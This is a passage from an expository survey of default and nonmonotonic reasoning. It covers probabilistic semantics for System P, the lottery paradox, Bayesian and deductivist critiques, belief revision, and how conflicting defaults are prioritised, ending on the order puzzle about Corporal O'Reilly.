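In *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P*, Gilio works out the exact guarantee for each of the six rules that Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor laid down for defaults, usually called System P. In the table, x and y are the probabilities of the two premises, in the order given. The And rule follows from the others.

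| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Guaranteed probability | If x = y = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | A ⇒ B, A ⇒ C | A ⇒ B ∧ C | x + y − 1 | 0.80 |
| Cut | A ∧ B ⇒ C, A ⇒ B | A ⇒ C | xy | 0.81 |
| Or | A ⇒ C, B ⇒ C | A ∨ B ⇒ C | xy / (x + y − xy) | 0.82 |
| Cautious monotony | A ⇒ C, A ⇒ B | A ∧ B ⇒ C | (x + y − 1) / y | 0.89 |

All four conclusions can fall below the threshold. The failure of Or is perhaps the most surprising. Suppose a village has ten chess players and ten singers. Nine people do both, and all nine own dogs, but the other chess player and the other singer don't own any. Then 90% of the chess players and 90% of the singers own dogs, but only 9 of the 11 people who play chess or sing do, which is 82%.

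### Probabilities that approach 1

In 1975 the philosopher Ernest Adams avoided these losses by dropping the fixed threshold. In Adams's semantics, a set of defaults entails A ⇒ B if we can make P(B | A) as close to 1 as we like by making the probabilities of the defaults close enough to 1. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that every probability function that gives each default at least 1 − δ gives P(B | A) at least 1 − ε. (The definition assumes that all the defaults can be this probable at once.)

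The rules in the table now hold. If the premises of cut have probabilities 1 − ε₁ and 1 − ε₂, the conclusion's chance of error is at most ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₁ε₂, which shrinks to 0 as ε₁ and ε₂ do. The chance of error for the other three rules also shrinks to 0 as the probabilities of their premises approach 1. Transitivity still fails, because P(flies | bird) can be as close to 1 as we like while no penguin flies.

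Adams's semantics also allows nothing beyond the six rules, though this is less obvious. Suppose a default does not follow from some others by the rules. In the finite case, there is then a ranked model, with situations arranged in levels of normality, in which the others are true and this one is false. We can turn the levels into probabilities by giving each situation on level n a weight of εⁿ and dividing by the total. As ε shrinks, the most normal A-situations take up nearly all of A's probability, so the probability of every default that is true in the model approaches 1. The false default has an exception among the most normal situations it covers, and that exception keeps a fixed share of their probability, so the default's probability does not approach 1.

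*Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning* credits Hector Geffner with showing that the two kinds of entailment are equivalent and calls the result surprising. Adams's semantics therefore has the same weakness as the six rules. Unlike System Z, it does not let us conclude that green birds fly.

A more serious problem is that real probabilities do not approach 1. Among the 1,000 birds, P(flies | bird) cannot exceed 0.99 as long as there are ten flightless penguins. To reach 0.999 we would have to remove at least nine of them, and as the probability approaches 1, the proportion of penguins must fall to zero. *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults* (2013) objects both that subclasses vanish and that nobody can find probabilities infinitely close to 1 in a real problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the semantics to idealisations such as frictionless planes. But physicists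 can usually estimate how much difference friction makes, while a reasoner can't determine from Adams's semantics alone how far to trust a conclusion drawn from ordinary defaults.

### Two repairs for ordinary probabilities

One repair keeps the rules but restricts the probabilities. Benferhat, Dubois and Prade (1999), in *Possibilistic and Standard Probabilistic Semantics of Conditional Knowledge Bases*, use what they call big-stepped distributions, in which each situation is more probable than all the less probable ones put together. For example:

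| Kind of bird | Probability |
|---|---|
| Flies, not a penguin | 0.60 |
| Does not fly, not a penguin | 0.30 |
| Penguin that does not fly | 0.07 |
| Penguin that flies | 0.03 |

A default A ⇒ B now means only that P(B | A) is above 0.5. Here "birds fly" has a probability of 0.63 and "penguins do not fly" has a probability of 0.7. Both are well below 1, but the six rules hold exactly. Within any group of situations, the most probable one is more probable than all the others combined, so B is more likely than not if and only if it is true in that situation. This is in effect reasoning with a preferential model that ranks situations by probability instead of normality.

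However, whether a distribution is big-stepped depends on how finely we describe the situations. If we divide the 0.60 into brown birds at 0.35 and green birds at 0.25, no situation is more probable than all the others combined.

Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly proposed a less demanding method. A reasoner dismisses any situation if another is more than q times as probable, and believes whatever is true in all those that remain. Let q be 10, and suppose that brown and green flying birds have a probability of 0.48 each, while brown and green flightless birds have 0.02 each. The reasoner dismisses both kinds of flightless bird and believes that the bird flies. New information can rule out situations, but it doesn't change the probability ratios between the remaining ones, so the same ordering still applies. This method also yields the six rules, and *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative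 probability* (2025) describes it as much less cumbersome than Adams's limits.

The other repair is to accept any probabilities and keep track of how much certainty each inference loses. Gilio gives an example about a party:

- if Linda comes, the party is great (at least 0.95);
- if Linda comes, Steve comes (at least 0.8);
- if both come, the party is not noisy (at least 0.9);
- if the party is not noisy, it is not great (at least 0.8).

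The six rules imply that Linda will stay away, because if she came the party would normally be both great and quiet, and quiet parties are normally not great. When probabilities are attached, Cut gives a probability of at least 0.72 that the party is quiet if Linda comes, and And gives at least 0.67 that it is both great and quiet. After four more steps, the lower bound on the probability that Linda stays away is only 0.47. Someone who used the rules without the probabilities would not notice how low this bound had become.

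Applying the rules one at a time also discards information. The last premise implies that the probability of a great, quiet party is at most 0.2. If Linda comes, that probability is at least 0.67, so the probability that she comes is at most 0.2/0.67, or about 0.3. Together, the premises therefore guarantee a probability of at least 0.7 that she stays away. Each of Gilio's bounds is exact for a single inference, but a long argument may need a calculation from all the premises at once, which Gilio's algorithms do by linear programming.

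### The lottery paradox

The philosopher Henry Kyburg raised a problem in 1961 for anyone who turns high probabilities into beliefs. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. A reasoner who believes whatever has a probability of at least 0.99 will believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on, because each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Together these beliefs imply that every ticket will lose, but the reasoner also believes that one will win.

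The probability that k particular tickets all lose is 1 − k/1,000. It is still 0.99 for ten tickets, but falls to 0.989 for eleven and to 0 for all 1,000. A higher threshold can help here, but it fails for a large enough lottery. For n equally likely outcomes, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, show that the reasoner's beliefs include everything that follows from them only if the threshold is above (n − 1)/n. In this lottery the threshold must be above 0.999, so the reasoner believes only what is certain.

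Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2004), in *Ordinal and Probabilistic Representations of Acceptance*, reply that the lottery paradox depends on the outcomes being equally likely. It cannot arise in a big-stepped distribution, where some situations are much more probable than others. This is true and helps identify when it is safe to reason with defaults, but it leaves open what to believe about a lottery.

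Kyburg would keep the belief that each ticket will lose and give up the rule And. In *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Kyburg 2013), written in the late 1980s, he lets a reasoner believe whatever follows from a single belief, but not everything that follows from several together. If the lottery is just large enough for the belief about one ticket to pass the threshold, the reasoner says that ticket 7 will lose but gives only a probability that tickets 7 and 8 will both lose. Kyburg considers this an advantage, because a conclusion that needs many uncertain premises should be harder to accept than one that needs a single premise.

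Pollock objects that people do reason from many uncertain premises. An engineer may calculate the size of a girder from 100 independent measurements, each with a probability of 0.99 of being right. The probability that all are right is only 0.37, yet the engineer uses them without hesitation. Pollock concludes that a deductive argument is as strong as its weakest premise. But if a single wrong measurement would make the bridge collapse, the engineer should hesitate at 0.37. If the engineer is right not to hesitate, this is arguably because the design tolerates some errors.

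Pollock's solution is to withhold belief about every ticket. The statistics give a reason to believe that ticket 7 will lose. But they give equally good reasons to believe that each of the other 999 will lose, and since one ticket must win, these reasons together support the conclusion that ticket 7 will win. The same goes for every ticket, so all the arguments are defeated, which Pollock calls collective defeat. The solution depends on the weakest-link principle, which gives the argument that ticket 7 will win a strength of 0.999. If we measured strength by probability, that argument would have a strength of 0.001, too weak to defeat the argument that ticket 7 will lose.

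Pollock supports this independently with the example of a one-dollar ticket that has one chance in a million of winning a billion dollars. Buying the ticket is clearly rational, but a person justified in believing that it would lose would have no reason to buy it. Kyburg can reply that his threshold depends on what is at stake. If no bet will be at odds longer than 10 to 1, a probability above 0.9 can be treated as certainty. When a one-dollar bet could win a billion, even 0.999999 is too low.

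Collective defeat could also spread too far. Any judgement that something is red belongs to some set of 10,000 colour judgements, at least one of which is probably wrong. If this defeated them all, nobody could trust their eyes. Pollock answers that the cases differ in how the beliefs bear on each other. If the other 999 tickets in a lottery lose, the remaining one must win, but if the other 9,999 colour judgements are right, the remaining one is no more likely to be wrong. By the same reasoning, Pollock concludes that an author may believe every claim in a book, and so believe that the book has no errors, even though books of that kind usually have some. Many readers will find this at least as odd as giving up the And rule.

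### The Bayesian case against defaults

Both solutions assume that a reasoner should turn probabilities into plain beliefs. A Bayesian reasoner can instead keep the probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, and the probability that they all lose is 0. There is no paradox, because the reasoner never accepts a claim as true just because it is very probable.

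The Bayesian can also explain much of what the special logics were built to do. Suppose that one object in five is red, and that in white light 95% of red objects and 1% of other objects look red. An object that looks red then has a probability of 0.96 of being red. Under a red lamp, everything looks red, so looking red is no evidence and the probability returns to 0.2. An undercutting defeater thus removes the support that the evidence gave, while a rebutting defeater can lower the probability below its starting value. The Bayesian does not have to add a condition about lamps to a rule, but does have to know how objects look under them.

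Probabilities also preserve differences that defaults discard. "Birds fly" looks the same in Reiter's logic whether 60% or 99.9% of birds fly, but the difference matters to someone choosing an action by its expected loss. There is also an argument from Frank Ramsey, which Kyburg accepts. A person who makes decisions using degrees of uncertainty that break the laws of probability can end up worse off whatever happens. Nor does updating require the evidence to be certain. If an observation E only changes its own probability to p, Jeffrey's rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis H as

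P(H | E) × p + P(H | ¬E) × (1 − p).

The oldest objection is that people do not know the probabilities. *Rational Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2013) quotes the complaint that the information needed to assign them "is not ordinarily available". Most people who know that birds fly could not say what proportion do. But a Bayesian does not need exact probabilities. Kyburg allows a set of probability functions in place of one, and Gilio's method needs only lower bounds. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* reads defaults as statistical statements and derives degrees of belief from them by the random-worlds method, which treats all possible worlds that fit the reasoner's knowledge as equally likely. These degrees of belief depend on how the reasoner's language divides up the worlds, so the choice of language supplies some of the missing information.

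Another objection is that reasoning with probabilities can take too much memory and computation. A full probability distribution over n yes-or-no propositions takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is over a billion for 30 propositions. Bayesian networks need far fewer if most propositions depend directly on only a few others, but calculations with them can still be very slow in the worst case. This is a reason to prefer defaults only if the default logic itself takes little computation, and Reiter's may not, because it has an exponential number of guesses to check.

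Generics that do not follow the statistics, such as those about egg-laying ducks and right-handed Canadians, are a problem for the view that "birds fly" means that a bird very probably flies. They are much less of a problem for a Bayesian theory of reasoning, since the probability is a better guide than the generic to whether a particular duck lays eggs or a particular Canadian is right-handed. The presumption of innocence is not a claim about probability either, but a Bayesian can explain it by the harm of convicting an innocent person.

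Kyburg raises what is probably the strongest objection to giving up plain belief altogether. He grants that a system could in principle assign every factual statement a probability strictly between 0 and 1. But scientists state most of their results without probabilities, and engineers take the strength of a material as given. Even a probability of 0.5 for heads on the next toss rests on accepting that about half of all tosses land heads, which could be false. A Bayesian can assign that statement a probability too, but must base it on further statements about past tosses and how people recorded them. In practice people eventually take some statement for granted, and they have to be ready to withdraw it.

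## The case against a special logic for exceptions

Deductivists agree that people accept uncertain statements and later withdraw them, but deny that this requires a new logic. On their view, someone who stops believing that Tweety flies has changed their premises but still uses ordinary deductive logic.

### What follows and what to believe

Israel argues that nonmonotonic logic confuses questions about proof with questions about what it is reasonable to believe. These questions differ even when every step of the reasoning is deductive. Suppose Ann believes that the shop always opens on Mondays and that today is Monday. She deduces that the shop is open. If she then finds it shut, she should give up one of her two beliefs, but no rule of deduction determines which. Her inference is nonmonotonic because new information makes her drop its conclusion, even though the logic she uses is monotonic.

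Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, takes a similar view, despite having helped to invent one of the first nonmonotonic logics. For Doyle, reasoning is an activity. Most of what follows from a person's beliefs is useless to them, so they have to choose which conclusions to draw, and the choice depends on what they want as well as on what they believe. Morgan (2000), in *The Nature of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, gives an example. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird has to say whether it can fly. If a correct "yes" wins $10,000 and nothing else has any effect, they should say "yes". If a wrong "yes" costs $10,000 and nothing else has any effect, they should say "no". The evidence is the same both times. (Their belief about Tweety could also be the same, so the example is better evidence about what to say than about what to believe.)

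Nutter's *What Else Is Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logics?* adds that such logics lose the distinction between a fully justified inference and a reasonable presumption. This is a fair complaint about a program that stores "Tweety flies" alongside what it has proved. It doesn't apply to Nute's defeasible logic, which separates what follows by strict rules alone from what follows defeasibly.

Israel's distinction is sound, but it leaves open whether a formal theory of defaults has anything to describe. Given a fixed body of information, some conclusions are reasonable and others are not, and logicians can study that relation too. The six rules of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor suggest that this relation has a stable structure, which seems much more important than whether to call the result "logic".

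Łukowski and Rudnicki (2024), in *Exploring the definition of non-monotonicity*, think it matters whether a logic is called nonmonotonic. They argue that many supposedly nonmonotonic logics either remove premises between steps or change the rules of inference, and so are really monotonic. In Reiter's logic, a reasoner who learns that Tweety is a penguin keeps every fact and default but can no longer apply one of the defaults. This is a change of rules if "the logic" means only the defaults that can still be applied. But if it means the procedure for determining which defaults can be applied, the rules stay the same and the procedure is nonmonotonic.

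### The unstated premise

Many deductivists treat a default argument as a deduction with an unstated premise. In Tweety's case, the premise is McCarthy's assumption that nothing about the bird is abnormal. When Tweety turns out to be a penguin, the speaker drops that premise.

This account is incomplete until someone specifies which premises a reasoner may assume. Morgan's proposal is an ordered list of hypotheses. The reasoner starts with what they know and goes down the list, adding each hypothesis that is consistent with everything accepted so far and skipping the others. They then draw conclusions by ordinary deduction. Morgan's list for Tweety is:

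1. No animal that is a bird and a penguin can fly.
2. Every animal that is a bird can fly.
3. No animal can fly.

If the reasoner knows only that Tweety is an animal, all three hypotheses are consistent with this, and the third implies that Tweety can't fly. If Tweety is also a bird, the second implies that it can fly, so the reasoner has to skip the third. If Tweety is a penguin as well, the first implies that it can't fly, so the reasoner skips the second.

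These are the right answers about Tweety, but the method fails when there is another bird. Suppose Tweety is a penguin, and the reasoner knows only that Polly is a bird. The second hypothesis is about every bird, so Tweety alone makes it inconsistent with what the reasoner has accepted, and the reasoner skips it. The third hypothesis is now consistent with everything else, and it implies that Polly can't fly. A better list would contain a separate hypothesis for each bird.

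### Defaults as hypotheses

David Poole had already done this, in work that led to a system called Theorist. In Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, defaults are possible hypotheses in a scientific theory. Let F be the facts and let D be a set of instances of the defaults, such as "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies". Then D explains a conclusion g if

- g follows from F and D together by ordinary deduction, and
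- F and D are consistent.

In Poole's example, the facts are that emus are birds, emus don't fly, Tweety is a bird and Edna is an emu. The default is that if something is a bird, it flies. The instance about Tweety is consistent with the facts and, together with them, implies that Tweety flies. The instance about Edna can't explain anything, because the facts imply that she is a bird that doesn't fly. If Tweety turns out to be an emu too, the explanation of Tweety's flying becomes inconsistent with the facts.

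If "emus do not fly" is also a default, "Edna flies" and "Edna does not fly" each have an explanation, and Poole adds a rule for choosing the more specific one. That rule doesn't help with Bill, the high-school dropout. Two hypotheses together explain his having a job: if he is a dropout, he is an adult, and if he is an adult, he has a job. Without a hypothesis that dropouts are unemployed, there is no rival explanation to choose.

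The logic is classical throughout. Morgan quotes a later paper in which Poole concludes that default reasoning is "not a problem with logic, but with how logic is used". But the set of explainable conclusions can shrink when a fact is added, so Theorist also defines a nonmonotonic relation between facts and conclusions. In fact, it is close to a special case of Reiter's logic. A hypothesis works like a normal default without a prerequisite:

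: bird(x) → flies(x) / bird(x) → flies(x).

Dropping the prerequisite allows reasoning by cases, as with Smith, who was either Amish or Quaker. It also lets a reasoner use a default backwards, which is riskier. Adults are typically not doctors. If all we know about Sue is that she is a doctor, the hypothesis "if Sue is an adult, she is not a doctor" explains her not being an adult. To prevent this, someone has to add the fact that doctors are adults. Reiter's default would not apply to Sue, because its prerequisite is that she is an adult, and we don't know that she is.

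### Retraction as a change of belief

Poole's reasoner works from the facts alone, whereas people usually start from everything they already believe. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how such beliefs should change. Let K be a set of beliefs that contains everything that follows from it by deduction, and let K ∗ α be the set that results from revising K to include α. Their main conditions are that

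- K ∗ α contains α;
- K ∗ α is consistent, unless α is itself a contradiction;
- if α is consistent with K, then K ∗ α contains just what follows from K and α together.

Two further conditions relate revising by α to revising by "α and β".

Suppose K contains "Tweety is a bird", "if Tweety is a bird, it flies", "if Tweety is a penguin, it is a bird" and "if Tweety is a penguin, it does not fly". K then also contains "Tweety flies" and "Tweety is not a penguin". A reasoner who learns that Tweety is a penguin has to withdraw that last belief and at least one of the conditionals. The theory ranks beliefs by how reluctant the reasoner is to give them up, which Gärdenfors called their entrenchment. If "if Tweety is a bird, it flies" is the least entrenched of the conditionals, the reasoner drops it and concludes that Tweety is a flightless bird.

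Makinson and Gärdenfors pointed out that this theory yields a nonmonotonic consequence relation. For a given K, let α ⇒ β mean that β is in K ∗ α. In the example, bird ⇒ flies, because the reasoner already believes that Tweety is a bird and learns nothing new. But (bird ∧ penguin) ⇒ flies is false. Under the full set of conditions, this relation obeys the six rules and rational monotony, so Stalnaker's example of the three composers is a problem for belief revision too. A theory meant to keep logic ordinary therefore ends up with much the same structure as the special logics. One difference, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, is that belief revision has a separate relation for each starting set of beliefs instead of one that is independent of anyone's perspective.

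The theory has a problem if the beliefs in K include defaults. Frank Ramsey suggested that a person should accept "if α, then β" exactly when they would accept β after revising their beliefs to include α. In 1986 Gärdenfors proved that this test conflicts with the conditions on revision.

To see why, suppose that Mia believes Tweety is a penguin, while Leo believes only that it is a penguin or an ostrich. Otherwise they agree, so Mia believes everything that Leo does. Both then learn that Tweety is an ostrich or an emu. Mia was wrong, and since her new beliefs must be consistent, she can't rule out both birds. Suppose she leaves open that Tweety is an emu. The news is consistent with what Leo believed, so he keeps "penguin or ostrich" and concludes that Tweety is an ostrich. By Ramsey's test, Leo already believed that if Tweety is an ostrich or an emu, it is not an emu. Mia believes everything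 that Leo does, so she believed this conditional too, and must now rule out an emu after all. (If Mia leaves open an ostrich instead, the same argument works with a Leo who starts with "penguin or emu".)

The argument assumes that Mia shares Leo's conditional beliefs as well as his factual ones, which is doubtful. She ruled out an emu only because she thought Tweety was a penguin, so she has no reason to accept his conditional. The simplest way to block the argument is to keep conditionals out of K. But then "Birds normally fly" is part of how a person revises their beliefs and not something they believe, so it is hard to explain how they could learn it or find out that it is false.

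The theory is also of little use to a reasoner whose beliefs are already inconsistent, because K then contains every sentence. Perlis, developing an idea of Israel's, argues that certain natural requirements on default reasoning lead to inconsistent beliefs, and that handling inconsistency is therefore central to common sense.

### Morgan's impossibility proofs

Morgan goes further than Israel and offers four proofs that a rational nonmonotonic logic is impossible. The fourth, like Gärdenfors's, concerns sentences that express what a reasoner would infer. Let Γ ⊢ A mean that A follows from the premises Γ in whatever logic is in question, and let s(B, A) be any sentence meant to express "if B, then A". Morgan makes four assumptions:

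1. Γ ∪ {A} ⊢ A.
2. If Γ ⊢ A and Γ ∪ {A} ⊢ B, then Γ ⊢ B.
3. If Γ ∪ {B} ⊢ A, then Γ ⊢ s(B, A).
4. If Γ ⊢ s(B, A), then Γ ∪ {B} ⊢ A.

The last two assumptions together are the deduction theorem. Suppose that Γ ⊢ A, and take any sentence B. By the first assumption, Γ ∪ {A, B} ⊢ A. By the third, Γ ∪ {A} ⊢ s(B, A). Since Γ ⊢ A, the second gives Γ ⊢ s(B, A), and the fourth then gives Γ ∪ {B} ⊢ A. Adding B has not removed the conclusion, so the logic is monotonic.

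The proof is valid, so a nonmonotonic logic must reject at least one assumption. Suppose Γ says that Tweety is a bird, A is "Tweety flies" and B is "Tweety is a penguin". Let s(B, A) be the material conditional, which is true if Tweety either is not a penguin or flies. In a preferential model, the first three assumptions hold, and they lead to the true statement that a bird normally either is not a penguin or flies. The fourth would then imply that a bird that is a penguin normally flies, which is false.

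For this conditional, the fourth assumption amounts to monotonicity, because "Tweety flies" deductively implies "Tweety either is not a penguin or flies". If s(B, A) instead makes the stronger claim that penguins normally fly, the third assumption fails. "Tweety flies" follows from "Tweety is a flying bird and a penguin", but one flying bird is no reason to think that penguins normally fly.

Morgan knows that nonmonotonic logicians have given up the deduction theorem, but thinks they lose too much by doing so. Without it, people can't freely convert "if Tweety is a bird and a penguin, then ..." into "if Tweety is a bird, then if it is a penguin, then ..." and back. Losing this convenient way of rewriting conditionals is a real drawback, but it doesn't make a logic irrational.

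Morgan's first proof doesn't use conditionals. In it, A follows from Γ only if every rational person finds A at least as believable as all the premises in Γ together. Adding premises can't make Γ more believable, so A still follows. But a person can rationally be certain that Tweety is a bird and only 99% sure that it flies. "Tweety flies" therefore doesn't follow from "Tweety is a bird" on this definition, which means the definition excludes defaults before the proof begins.

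The second proof uses degrees of belief that are conditional on the premises, and requires that an inference be acceptable whatever else a rational person takes for granted. A rational person might already take it for granted that Tweety is a penguin, so the inference from "bird" to "flies" fails this test too. Morgan rightly concludes that defaults contain empirical assumptions about the world. Nonmonotonic logicians need not disagree, because they list the defaults as part of the reasoner's information. They can even give a monotonic logic of defaults. If one default follows from others by the six rules, it holds in every preferential model in which the others hold, so it still follows when more defaults are added. The relation between facts and conclusions about Tweety is still nonmonotonic.

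In place of a special logic, Morgan suggests that a reasoner considers only some of the situations in which the premises are true, and concludes whatever is true in all the situations considered. This is very close to a preferential model, except that Morgan leaves the choice of situations to research on how people think. Such research could show which situations people choose, but would not by itself establish which they ought to choose. The six rules are one attempt to describe a sensible choice.

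### McDermott's change of mind

Drew McDermott, who had devised a nonmonotonic logic with Doyle, later attacked what he called logicism in his paper "A critique of pure reason" (1987). Logicism is roughly the view that AI researchers should write down what people know as logical axioms and treat most reasoning as deduction from them. Reichgelt (1987) counts McDermott among those who had once held this view.

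His doubts rested partly on a technical result. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) describes a simple story in which someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots a person. By default, facts stay as they are, so the gun should stay loaded and the victim should die. But the logics they examined, including Reiter's and circumscription, allowed equally well a version in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives. Other researchers soon proposed logics that gave priority to keeping earlier facts unchanged. Hanks and McDermott replied that "the real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion", meaning the rule for choosing between the two versions. Researchers had found that rule by thinking about time and causes, and had then looked for axioms that would produce it.

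McDermott also argued that much reasoning, such as working out how a soda cup came to be empty, is not deductive. Logicists could add further theories about how to use their axioms, but if those theories can be of any kind, he wrote, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all" (quoted in Bobrow and Stefik, 1987, *Searching Beyond Reason*).

None of this helps the deductivist. To use Morgan's ordered list, someone would have to rank "the gun stays loaded" above "the victim stays alive", and ordinary logic provides no more reason for that order than a special logic does. Ranking beliefs by entrenchment has the same problem.

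McCarthy answered in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) that the field was less than ten years old and that his group alone already had two formalisms that solved the shooting problem. He agreed that the inference about the soda cup involves more than deduction, but held that deduction is essential to it. He also bet that anyone who found another way to express common-sense knowledge would end up reintroducing most of logic. His reply addresses the technical failure but not the complaint about where the priorities come from, since his group had also built in a priority for earlier events.

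Doyle, who agreed with most of the critique, has a better answer to the complaint that giving up logicism leaves designers with nothing but programming. He regards a default as a preference for making a particular assumption. Designers can write down and examine such preferences, as they can beliefs, before writing any code.

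## What to conclude when defaults conflict

If a default is a preference for making an assumption, as Doyle holds, a reasoner still has to know which preference gives way when two of them conflict. Reiter's logic does not settle this even for penguins. Let the facts be that Tweety is a penguin and that all penguins are birds, and let the defaults be

bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

penguin(x) : ¬flies(x) / ¬flies(x).

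These defaults conflict in the same way as the two about Nixon, so there are again two extensions, one in which Tweety flies and one in which it does not. But almost everyone is sure that Tweety, being a penguin, does not fly, whereas people are unsure what to conclude about Nixon.

### Exceptions written by hand or found by a program

Reiter and Criscuolo's remedy for the high-school dropouts works here too. The default about birds becomes

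bird(x) : flies(x) ∧ ¬penguin(x) / flies(x)

and no longer applies to Tweety. Poole objected that whoever writes such a rule has to know about every narrower default that might override it, and has to rewrite it whenever a new one turns up. He wanted specificity, the principle that a default about a narrower class beats a conflicting default about a wider one, to come from the rules themselves.

His test compares explanations, which are sets of default instances that imply a conclusion when added to the facts. Let N be the facts that hold in every case, such as "emus are birds", as opposed to facts about one case, such as "Edna is an emu". Suppose D₁ explains g₁ and D₂ explains g₂. Then D₁'s explanation is more general than D₂'s if there is a possible fact p such that

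- N, p and D₁ together imply g₁;
- N, p and D₂ together do not imply g₂;
- N, p and D₂ together do not imply g₁.

The last condition excludes facts that give g₁ away without any help from D₁.

Suppose birds fly by default and emus do not. If we knew only that Edna was a bird, we could still explain her flying but not her failure to fly, so the explanation of her flying is more general. The reverse does not hold. If we knew that she was an emu, both explanations would work, because emus are birds. If we knew simply that she did not fly, the last condition would exclude that fact. The reasoner therefore prefers the more specific explanation and concludes that Edna does not fly. (The possible facts must not include disjunctions. "Edna is an emu or does not fly" would meet all three conditions for the reverse comparison and produce a tie.)

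The test also works when the narrower class only usually falls within the wider one. University students are typically adults, and adults typically have jobs, but students typically do not. Suppose Fred is a student. If we knew only that he was an adult, we could explain his having a job but not his lacking one, so the test favours the conclusion that he has no job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this weak specificity, and uses "strong specificity" for cases where the narrower class falls strictly within the wider one, as with emus and birds. In Nixon's case each explanation is more general than the other, so the test leaves the conflict open, as it should.

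Poole also found a case in which the test gives an odd result. His example is abstract, but we can read it as being about two students, Fred and Gina, who share a flat. They get a housing grant if neither has a job and no grant if both do. Each student probably has no job, so they should get the grant. But the explanation for a grant also works if we know only that Fred is a student and Gina has no job, and the explanation for no grant does not. The explanation for no grant works if we know only that both are adults, which is not enough for the other explanation. Each is therefore more general than the other, and the test produces a tie.

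Delgrande and Schaub, in *Compiling Specificity into Approaches to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, use the ranking method of System Z to do the rewriting automatically. Their program looks for the smallest sets of rules that conflict and differ in rank, such as "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly". If we remove any one of the three, the conflict or the difference in rank disappears. The program then adds the narrower rule to the consistency condition of the wider one:

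bird(x) : flies(x) ∧ (penguin(x) → ¬flies(x)) / flies(x).

Penguins do not fly, so if x flies, x is not a penguin, and this condition simplifies to flies(x) ∧ ¬penguin(x). A careful person writing the default by hand would have used the same condition. For penguins, then, the choice between the two remedies makes no logical difference and only determines who does the maintenance.

### Where specificity is the wrong principle

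Pollock rejected specificity as a general principle but accepted it for statistical reasoning, where he gave it a special undercutting defeater. Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, justifies the statistical case by the requirement to use all the relevant evidence. Someone who applies the figure for birds to a bird they know is a penguin ignores some of that evidence. This justification does not apply to Pollock's rules about perception or memory, which are not based on the make-up of a class.

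Even in statistics, ranking the narrower default above the wider one is not enough. In an example of Horty's that Prakken discusses, Larry is a public defender who rents a home in Brentwood. Lawyers are rich, but public defenders are not. People who live in Brentwood are rich, but those who rent there are not. If we only rank each narrower default above its own wider one, the default about lawyers still conflicts with the one about renters, and neither has priority. The defaults about Brentwood residents and public defenders conflict in the same way. Dung's definitions then leave open whether Larry is rich, although both reasons for thinking he is are bad. Prakken solves this by letting the narrower class undercut the inference from the wider one. The defaults about lawyers and residents then no longer apply to Larry, and the other two both support the conclusion that he is not rich.

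In law, an overridden rule can apply again when the rule that overrode it is itself overridden. In one example, theft carries a maximum of six years in prison, a higher-priority rule lowers the maximum to three if the thief was poor, and a rule with the highest priority requires more than four for theft during a riot. Prakken thinks a poor thief in a riot should get between four and six years, because the riot rule overrides the poverty rule and the general maximum applies again. Defaults about wealth can work differently. Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires, new ones tend to have less than half a million, and new ones in a certain department have at least half a million. We should not return to the first default and expect a new employee in that department to be a millionaire. The two cases have the same form, so a logic based only on form will get one of them wrong. The effect of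 a narrower default depends on what the defaults are for. In statistics it shows that the wider one is poor evidence, while in sentencing it may only outweigh the wider one.

Law also has rival principles. A higher law beats a lower one (*lex superior*), and a later law beats an earlier one (*lex posterior*). Suppose an old national statute bans vehicles from parks, and a new city by-law allows electric scooters there. The by-law is later and more specific, but the ban stands if the city has no power to override national law. Delgrande and Schaub (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in Default Logic*, note that authority takes priority over recency, so lawyers need to rank these principles as well as the laws themselves.

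For this reason Rintanen (1998) and others treat a priority simply as an ordering of the defaults, wherever it comes from, and Horty does the same. In an example from the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults*, ranking the Quaker default above the Republican one leaves a single extension, in which Nixon is a pacifist. The ordering need not be fixed in advance. Brewka's *Reasoning About Priorities in Default Logic* (1994) lets extensions contain statements about which default has priority, and discards any extension if no ordering compatible with its statements would produce it. Horty's earlier paper, also called *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), covers priorities that a reasoner works out using defaults.

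Delgrande and Schaub warn, however, that specificity is not just another way to rank defaults. Suppose that, by default, Canadians speak English, people in Quebec speak French, and people in the north of Quebec speak Cree. If someone from the north of Quebec does not speak Cree, it is sensible to try the next default and conclude that they speak French. But suppose the defaults are that animals walk, birds fly, and penguins swim. If a penguin is afraid of water, we should not try the next default and conclude that it flies.

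### The order puzzle

Priorities cause a further problem when one default supplies the prerequisite of another. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, work through a well-known example about a Corporal O'Reilly, who has three orders:

- the Captain, the lowest-ranking of the three officers, wants the heat on in winter;
- the Major wants the window shut in winter;
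- the Colonel, who outranks both, wants the window open whenever the heat is on.

It is winter (A). In increasing order of priority, the Captain's rule is that A supports turning on the heat (B), a second rule is that A supports not-C, and the Colonel's rule is that B supports C. The Colonel's rule is the strongest, but it cannot apply until someone has followed the Captain's rule, the weakest, and turned on the heat.

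The greedy procedure always applies the highest-ranking order it can without contradiction. At the start, the heat is off, so the Colonel's order does not apply. The corporal shuts the window for the Major and then turns on the heat for the Captain. The Colonel's order now applies, but it conflicts with the shut window, so the corporal ignores it.

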